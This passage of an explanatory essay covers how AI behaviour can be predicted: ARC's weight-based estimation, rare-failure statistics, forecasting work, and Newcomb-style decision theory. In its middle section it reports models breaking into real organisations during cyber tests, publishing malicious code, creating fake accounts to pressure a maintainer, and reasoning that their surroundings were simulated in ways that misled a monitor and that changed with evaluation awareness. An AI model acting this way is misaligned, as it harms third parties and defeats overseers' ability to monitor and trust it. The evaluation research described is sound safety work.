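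The advantage was greater for rare events, which sampling usually misses. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new algorithm used about as many operations as N runs of the network and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with an error of under 30%. For example, a million runs would probably not produce an event with a probability of one in 100 million, so an estimate of one in 130 million would be much more useful than sampling.

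These algorithms are not yet practical tools. They often take longer to run than sampling despite using fewer operations, because nobody has seriously adapted them to the hardware. They also do worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, tracking more cumulants helps a lot when a network is much wider than deep and not at all when its width and depth are equal. Matching sampling when depth grows in proportion to width remains an open problem.

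The most serious limitation is that the networks are untrained. A random network does nothing useful, and its numbers stay close to a normal distribution, which is why a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can create patterns like the one in the last row of the table above, but that involve many more neurons. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random before training changes it. ARC hopes to update an explanation after each small change to the weights, and expects this to be much harder. It has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer is trained.

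In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms, promising at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), the contestant skye_nygaard reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling benchmark. The method used the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network. Well-chosen inputs can evidently beat random ones even if nobody learns why a network behaves as it does. Beating random sampling is still a useful test for ARC's methods, but passing it doesn't show that a method will find a rare catastrophe.

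### Christiano's bet

Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, assesses the prospects of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights in *Returning to ARC*. Suppose you generate mathematics problems at random from a simple recipe and give them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. You can find out how often it solves them by running it, but nobody can work out the rate from its weights. In mathematics or physics, researchers would expect to explain such an easily measured result eventually, but in machine learning there seems to be no hope of doing so soon.

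In the comments on the essay, Christiano said that ARC still couldn't fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has only 432 parameters, while GPT-5.6 may have trillions.

ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation takes little more work than finding the behaviour did, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If the plan won't work, he thinks ARC has a good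 chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

A person could not read an explanation of this kind, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Christiano gives the example of a chess program. With the explanation, an estimator could calculate how often the program would win from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program stopped trying to win in certain positions, the estimated chance of winning from them would fall, although the estimate would not show why. Someone using the intentional stance would miss this drop, because that approach assumes the program wants to win.

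### What could still go wrong

The most immediate objection is that finding explanations could take too much computation. Christiano points out that mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. But those were patterns that people could notice. Training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time and can find patterns that nobody would have thought of, so the history of mathematics may be a poor guide to how hard they are to explain. ARC proposes to build the explanation during training, one adjustment at a time, using at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for training. If the explanation took as much computation as the training, developers would have to pay twice as much for each model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe, but nobody would pay for an explanation that took a million times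 as much.

Cryptographic results also show that, under standard assumptions, some functions can hide behaviour from every efficient method of inspection.

Even an explanation that needed little computation would not guarantee a correct estimate, because the matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to be able to check that the explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable because the explanation would come from a process that developers had designed to be accurate on average. ARC says that adding a check would multiply the computation needed by about the number of parameters, which could be in the billions. With a compact proof, a false explanation could never make the guarantee too strong, but an overseer who relied on this kind of estimate would have to trust the process that produced the explanation. That matters most if a capable AI system helped to write the explanation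 and had goals that a low estimate would serve.

Estimating an average also requires a precise description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics as cases where one exists. But no one can write down the distribution of emails and invoices that an AI agent will receive next year. Christiano accepts that ARC would have to learn a model of the world from data and use that instead. The estimate would then be only as good as the learned model. If the model omitted a type of fraud, the average would not account for it, however well anyone understood the agent.

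Finally, someone has to choose what to estimate. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that the weights determine what a model computes but not which of its actions count as serving people's intentions, since that depends on the people and the situation. Christiano would ask a question with a more definite answer, such as how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something terrible. The estimated probability should jump when a model begins an attempt to seize control, but he concedes that it won't if the model can also ensure that the investigation finds nothing.

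## What does running a copy tell you about the system in use?

Running a copy of an AI system shows what the system does in the situations its testers thought to create, and roughly how often its common behaviours occur. It is a poor guide to rare failures, and it can mislead when the test differs from real use in a way that affects the system. Nobody can yet work out a large language model's behaviour from its weights, so the companies that build these models depend heavily on running them before release.

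A copy of a language model is less informative than a copy of a sorting program. The model normally picks each word at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so two runs on the same input can produce different outputs. One run shows only one possible output of the original, so testers have to run the copy many times to estimate how often the original would produce each one.

### What a clean series of runs rules out

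Suppose a company runs a payment agent on N realistic invoices and the agent makes no mistakes. If it fails with probability p on each invoice, independently of the others, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. Statisticians usually quote the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A failure rate above 3/N would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is the 95% upper bound.

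After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is one failure in 1,000, so the system could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. That may be acceptable if each failure costs a few dollars. If one failure could ruin the company, the bound has to be far lower, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean runs. A single failure in those runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million. The bound also holds only if the test invoices come from the same distribution as the real ones.

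### Extrapolating from near-failures

A record of passes and failures leaves out how close each pass came to being a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request might give in once in 50 attempts at the same wording, or once in a billion, and a single refusal doesn't show which. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this missing information to forecast failures that no test had produced. Their method works like this:

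1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted output, either from the word probabilities the model calculates or by running the same query many times. This is the query's elicitation probability.
2. Rank the queries. In a test of 1,000, the highest elicitation probability indicates the level that about one query in 1,000 will reach.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of their rarity.
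4. Extend the line to read off the level that one query in 100,000, for example, would reach.

The assumption that the line is straight comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random quantities. In the invented example below, a straight line means that −log p halves each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the query | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
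|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log p | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Elicitation probability p | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% |

Somebody who tested 1,000 queries would measure the first two columns and forecast the other two. The system would almost always refuse even the worst query in the test, but the worst of 100,000 queries would succeed more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 queries about each. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Forecasting too low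 is more dangerous than forecasting too high because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The researchers also gave a model many standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power or keep it from being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions where developers would need a forecast, which are those where no instruction in the test had raised this probability above one half.

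Small probabilities also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, even though an attacker would have little reason to try any single query.

These forecasts are useful, but they too assume no distribution shift, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt. The method also needs near-failures to extrapolate from. If an agent handles every ordinary invoice perfectly and fails only in a situation the test never creates, its elicitation probabilities in the test may all be close to zero and give no sign of the failure.

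### Simulating an agent or reading its plan

A tester can try to predict an agent's next few moves by running a copy in a model of its surroundings or by looking inside the agent for a plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared the two methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

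The experiment used four agents trained by rewarding success. MuZero searches through sequences of moves in a learned model of the game. Thinker also plans in a learned model, but has learned for itself how to use it. DRC has no separate planning procedure, though it plays better when it has more time to compute, as a planner would. IMPALA chooses its moves without planning. The task was to predict an agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

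A predictor given only the current position and move got MuZero's next five moves right 40% of the time. When it was also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87% of the time. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately, perhaps because any plans it contains are in a form that is hard to read.

For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also trained a world model, a network that predicts what the game will look like after each move, and ran the agent in it for five steps. Predictions from these simulations were even better than those from the planners' plans, because the world model was a nearly perfect copy of the game.

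Chung and colleagues then made accurate simulation difficult by shrinking the world model, making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displaying the player up to one square away from its true position. Accuracy in predicting moves generally fell more for simulation than for plan-reading. They suggest that a poor world model produces positions the agent never met in training, so the agent behaves oddly, while a planner can still form a usable plan from a slightly wrong picture. When the task was to predict whether the agent would step on a certain square, neither method consistently held up better.

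This comparison is two years old and used small agents in a puzzle with fixed rules. A language model's closest equivalent to a plan is its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Tests that went wrong provide the best recent evidence on whether that text predicts a model's actions.

### Tests that reached real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four incidents occurred in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had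 left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system, but stopped when it realised that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and also broke into a third party's machine.

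In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards seeing the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't one.

Anthropic helped establish this by restarting copies of a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changing the evidence in front of them and observing whether their actions changed. Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of these runs. The rate was almost the same, 67%, when a registration record showed that the company had existed for years. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a forceful note in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's actions evidently depended on permission rather than on whether the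 company was real. The original transcript alone could not have shown this, and repeating the experiment on the real company would have been irresponsible.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made its task impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as intended. But the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

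### Asking a copy and watching it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

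*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used copies to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known more. The researchers resumed the task just before the model submitted the code, using a summary of its work so far with up to 16 clarifications added. Some clarifications suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and others stated this outright. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

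Asking a copy what it thinks of an action is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet given all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

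Reading a model's chain of thought can fail in a similar way. Anthropic gave the transcript of Mythos 5's earlier incident to a monitor, an AI system that reviews finished transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, since the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written down the harm it caused.

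MuZero's plan in Sokoban comes from the same search that selects its moves, whereas a language model's reasoning can include a justification that has little influence on its next action. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers use such tools. Every invalid argument the researchers observed supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

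### Five tests and five different rates

Both organisations then ran newer models in simulated versions of these situations. The table compares three of Anthropic's models. The first two rows come from restarting the models at a critical point in a real transcript, and the other three rows come from new simulated tasks.

| What the model did | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went ahead at a critical point in Mythos 5's incident (Anthropic) | 77% | 0% | 15% |
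| Went ahead at a critical point in the research model's incident (Anthropic) | 62% | nearly 100% | 25% |
| Took a severely harmful action in a new exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to get out of a restricted environment (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

The tests measured different things, so the rates should differ somewhat. But Opus 5's results range from perfectly safe to almost always harmful, and are nearly opposite even between the two transcripts. Anthropic warns that its rates for the new exercise are probably too high, because an AI auditor controlled the surroundings and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worst in every row but one, so the tests are better evidence of which model is more dangerous than of how often any model would cause harm in real use.

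The last row comes from 100 simulated exercises in which the model had already failed to solve its task by permitted means. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of its runs, while Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did in 500. By the 3/N rule, the rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in such exercises are probably below 1% and 0.6%, respectively. But the researchers ran the same 100 exercises several times. If the outcome depends mainly on the exercise, N should be closer to 100, which puts the bound near 3% for both models.

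The reasons a model didn't attack matter too. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. When GPT-5.5 stopped, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 could therefore attack if given an easier target, and so could a more capable successor.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it realises that its surroundings are simulated, it may act more recklessly because nobody can get hurt, and the test will then overestimate the danger. The test can also underestimate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual when it realises that someone is checking its conduct.

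Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for both. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, they found a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. They found the same in 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in less than 10% of every other model's. They considered Astra's results too hard to interpret and left them out of the main analysis of the incident.

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. The problem has continued with newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

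Searching a model's reasoning finds only the awareness of being tested that the model writes down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question may have suggested the answer, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two. Some agents might also choose their actions because they know that somebody may be simulating them.

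In every run of Anthropic's new exercise in which a model caused severe harm, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. Causing harm in a situation it believes is fake doesn't show that a model would do the same in one it believes is real.

But the incidents showed that Mythos 5 also concluded that its surroundings were simulated when they were real. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal use. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated. This is clearly right for Mythos 5. It is less obvious for GPT-6 Astra, which was right about its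 surroundings, although its instructions still ruled out the attacks.

### Situations that nobody can stage

Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. It has since added one to its standard tests. The gap was easy to fill once someone noticed it, but Anthropic expects others remain.

Long runs are also hard to predict from a copy, because a model's earlier steps affect its later ones. A copy with the right weights but without that history can give the wrong prediction. The incidents happened in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from its incident, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been after hours of work.

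Some situations can't be staged convincingly. To find out whether an agent would misuse control of a power grid, testers must either give it that control, which is the risk they wanted to avoid, or pretend to. The pretence has to withstand any check the agent makes. In one of UK AISI's simulated runs, Mythos 5 reasoned that a website must be genuine because nobody could have forged its digital certificate, when the simulator had only generated plausible text. In another run, Opus 5 considered whether the certificates would pass a real mathematical check, which invented text is very unlikely to do. As agents get better at such checks, the simulator has to improve too.

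### Tests built from real use

Developers can avoid some of these problems by starting from real use instead of inventing a scenario. They take a record of something people asked an older model to do and let the new model continue from there, so the situation is realistic. OpenAI uses the name "deployment simulation" for its forecasts of misaligned behaviour from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The 0.76% figure, from the same section of its report, is far below the 24% and 89% at which two OpenAI models called their results fabricated in UK AISI's invented exercises. The models and measures differ, but the gap suggests that records of real use give a model much less reason to suspect a test.

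Anthropic's restarts from its incident transcripts are tests of this kind, and they produced the clear result about Opus 4.7 and permission. But the new model starts from a history of actions it might never have taken, and in most of these tests Anthropic observed only its next step. Observing more steps requires simulating the world's responses, since nobody can repeat a real deletion or payment, and the model may then be able to tell that the responses are simulated.

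Real use also contains few examples of the worst events. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other activity. It found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as severe. A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had about a 1.5% chance of including one of the seven. Records of past use are therefore a good source of tests for common behaviour, but developers have to look for dangerous situations deliberately. Past records also can't include a situation that arises only because a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

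### The costs of running

Running a system can do the harm that the test was supposed to prevent, as happened when Claude entered other people's systems during testing. The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of an isolated environment, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected tests to the internet, and UK AISI did so deliberately. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring, and that nobody should test without it.

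Better isolation makes a test safer but less like real use. UK AISI's replays were safe because a simulator produced every result, but this also made GPT-6 Astra's behaviour hard to interpret. Testers can watch a realistic run and stop it at the first sign of trouble, but this works only if the monitor detects the trouble in time. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded would not have detected it in time.

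A detailed enough simulation might also matter morally in itself. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky worried that an AI trying to predict people might build models of them so detailed that the models were people too. The AI could then create, hurt and delete people just by making predictions. Nick Bostrom calls such harm "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a superintelligence running trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, then destroying them once they are no longer useful.

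The worry depends on the disputed assumption that a computation can be conscious, and on how much detail a prediction needs. A thermostat's model of a room contains no people, and the simulated people in today's tests are mostly a few lines of text that another language model wrote. The model under test is a harder case because researchers disagree about whether such systems could have experiences that matter. If they could, the number of runs would matter too, and the 3/N rule can require millions.

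Yudkowsky proposed a test, called a nonperson predicate, that a program would have to pass before anyone ran it. The predicate returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. A sound static analyser similarly accepts false alarms to avoid missing real errors. Nobody has a nonperson predicate for detailed models of minds. Running the program to find out would defeat the purpose, because if it did contain a person, that person would already exist.

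## What changes when the system is also predicting you?

A system that can predict its predictor may act differently because of the prediction, and reasoning further can leave it worse off. It may also matter to the system whether someone reasons about it or runs a copy of it, because it could be the copy.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

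| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is always right, the only possible results are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Nozick, quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, reported that people divide almost evenly on which to choose, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly".

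The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for people who take one box to do better on average than people who take both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, which gives one-boxers an average of $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000. Any accuracy above 50.05% favors one-boxers. Choosing at random doesn't help either. Aaronson points out that if you take one box with probability p, the predictor can fill the box with probability p, so your average winnings are 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

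You can predict the predictor in the usual two ways, by relying on its track record or by trying to work out what it forecast.

### An agent that can run its predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher described a version in which an agent does worse by working out the forecast. The predictor can't run the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The agent can run the predictor, so it knows whether the opaque box is full before it chooses. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether that box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor and relied on the predictor's known accuracy would take only the opaque box and get $1,000,000.

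Researchers call this problem "agent simulates predictor". An agent that can run its predictor could also do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, as in the diagonal argument. The predictor stays accurate here only because the agent prefers to take both boxes whatever the forecast is.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a simpler game with the same moral, invented by Vladimir Slepnev, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A person and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. The person therefore gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even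 though the agent is the better predictor.

### Two cases with proofs

Slepnev also devised a formal model in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), and the other uses ZFC, a stronger system that can prove PA is sound. PA can't prove that ZFC is sound.

The agent first searches for a proof that one of its actions earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if it proves the agent will take one box.

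| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | all PA proofs | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | $1,000 |

In case 1, the agent trusts the predictor:

1. ZFC proves that PA is sound. The agent can therefore prove that if the predictor finds a proof of one-boxing, the agent will take one box.
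2. The agent's own search always ends. If it takes one box, PA can prove this by writing out every step of the agent's run, and the predictor will find the proof.
3. So the opaque box is full exactly if the agent takes one box. The agent can prove this, and hence that taking one box earns $1,000,000 and taking both earns $1,000.
4. The agent finds no proof that an action earns $1,001,000. If it did, it would take that action and earn a different amount. ZFC could prove that too, which would make ZFC inconsistent.
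5. The agent then looks for $1,000,000, finds the proof about taking one box, and takes one box. The predictor proves that it will and fills the box.

In case 2, the agent can work out the forecast:

1. The predictor's search always ends, so PA can prove what the forecast is by writing out every step of the search.
2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both earns $1,001,000, and takes both.
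3. If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both earns $1,000. As long as PA is consistent, it finds no proof of a larger amount, so it again takes both.
4. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

*Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles* reaches the same two results with oracles instead of limits on proof length. Oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions no program can.

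The first agent never computes the forecast. It knows a property of the predictor that connects the forecast to its own choice. The second agent has more computing power and uses it to find the forecast directly. It can then prove that taking one box earns nothing, which hides the fact that an agent designed to take one box would have found the box full. In its defence, the second agent has no proof that it can trust the predictor, because PA can't prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable, but it still gets $999,000 less than the first agent.

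### Deciding before you look

The obvious solution is for the agent to commit to a policy before it sees the evidence or computes the forecast. The policy specifies what the agent will do for anything it might see.

Soares and Fallenstein show what this achieves in a case of blackmail. A researcher who can predict an AI agent perfectly has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent is sure to pay. An agent that waits until the release to decide will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. If the agent's policy is never to pay, the researcher predicts this and doesn't release it.

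*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes an approach to the agent-simulates-predictor problem: run a logical inductor for a short time, use its rough early beliefs to choose a policy, and then run it for longer. The policy determines how the agent uses the later, better beliefs. If the first stage is short enough, the predictor can run it too, and will respond to whichever policy the agent picks. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast at that stage, so it can see that a policy of taking one box goes with a full box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

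Choosing when to stop the first stage is harder. An agent that stops too early has beliefs close to nonsense and may commit to a silly policy, while one that stops too late already knows the forecast. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it includes no guidance on when to stop. In a later comment on the post, Martín Soto argues that no general solution exists, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about it or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

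The method also seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent sometimes tries actions at random in order to learn, and a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as a random trial. Staying put earns 5, crossing safely earns 10, and being blown up earns 0. If the agent could prove that crossing earns 0, it would cross only as a random trial, so crossing would earn 0. The agent can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing earns 0. It therefore stays put, although it could have crossed safely. The post only sketches this proof, and Christiano doubted it in the comments.

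### The case for taking both boxes

Many philosophers think it is rational to take both boxes. According to causal decision theory, you should consider only what your action causes, and your choice can't put money in a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise you to take both. On this view, people who take only the opaque box end up richer because the predictor rewards them for being irrational. According to evidential decision theory, you should take only the opaque box, because people who do so can expect to find the million.

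In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both boxes, while accepting that one-boxers end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever somebody runs or predicts that procedure. Schwarz objects that the agent must then suppose that a fixed procedure has a different output, which is mathematically false, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition. They acknowledge that this question is open. The gap is serious because the agent in case 2 went wrong by drawing conclusions from a choice it was never going to make.

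The two sides agree more about how to build an agent than about how to choose. The economist Robin Hanson commented on Aaronson's post that at the moment of choice you are better off taking both boxes, but that just before the predictor finishes studying you, you are better off being someone who will take one. So even under the causal theory, a developer who writes an agent's code before anyone predicts its behavior has reason to make it a one-boxer. But the timing matters. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor based its forecast on your DNA at birth, then under the causal theory you should take both boxes at every point in your life.

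### You may be the copy

Aaronson found a way to justify taking one box without believing that choices affect the past. You could base your choice on anything in your mind, such as whether a word you remember from childhood has an odd number of letters. A reliable predictor would therefore have to reproduce everything in your mind, which Aaronson thinks amounts to running a copy of you. The copy faces the same boxes and has the same thoughts, so you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy.

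If you are the copy, your choice does cause the predictor to fill the box. Cooper and colleagues work out what follows if you give each possibility a probability of one half. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if you are the copy and loses $1,000 if you are the original, so on average it is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Even a causal decision theorist should then take one box. A probability of just over 1 in 1,001 of being the copy would be enough. The argument assumes that the copy cares how much the original earns.

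So the method of prediction can matter to whoever is being predicted. A predictor that uses your DNA, or your record in earlier games, doesn't run a copy that could be you. One reader told Aaronson that if this solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you had heard of and agreed with it. You would then have no reason to think you were a copy, and taking both boxes would look best again. Cooper and colleagues suggest, as a possible reply, that perhaps you should identify with anything certain to act exactly as you do, even if it isn't a simulation.

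They also studied less reliable predictors. A predictor with 75% accuracy might toss a coin, then fill the box at random on heads and run a copy of you on tails. Your chance of being the copy is then a quarter or a third, depending on which theory of such probabilities you accept, and either is high enough to justify the best policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach can justify the best policy whenever other agents' behaviour depends smoothly on yours. If their behaviour can change abruptly, as with the predictor that has a 95% threshold, then in some cases no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities works.

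### Two programs that predict each other

In Newcomb's problem, only one side acts on a forecast. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns one more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two players who can't predict each other will normally both defect.

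Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. If both programs run the other to see whether it cooperates, neither ever moves, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end. The players could instead submit programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but then even an extra comment in one program's code would make both programs defect.

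LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, replace running with proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. It might seem that two FairBots could just as easily both defect, but Slepnev proved in 2012 that they cooperate:

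1. Suppose PA proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each will find the proof, so both will cooperate.
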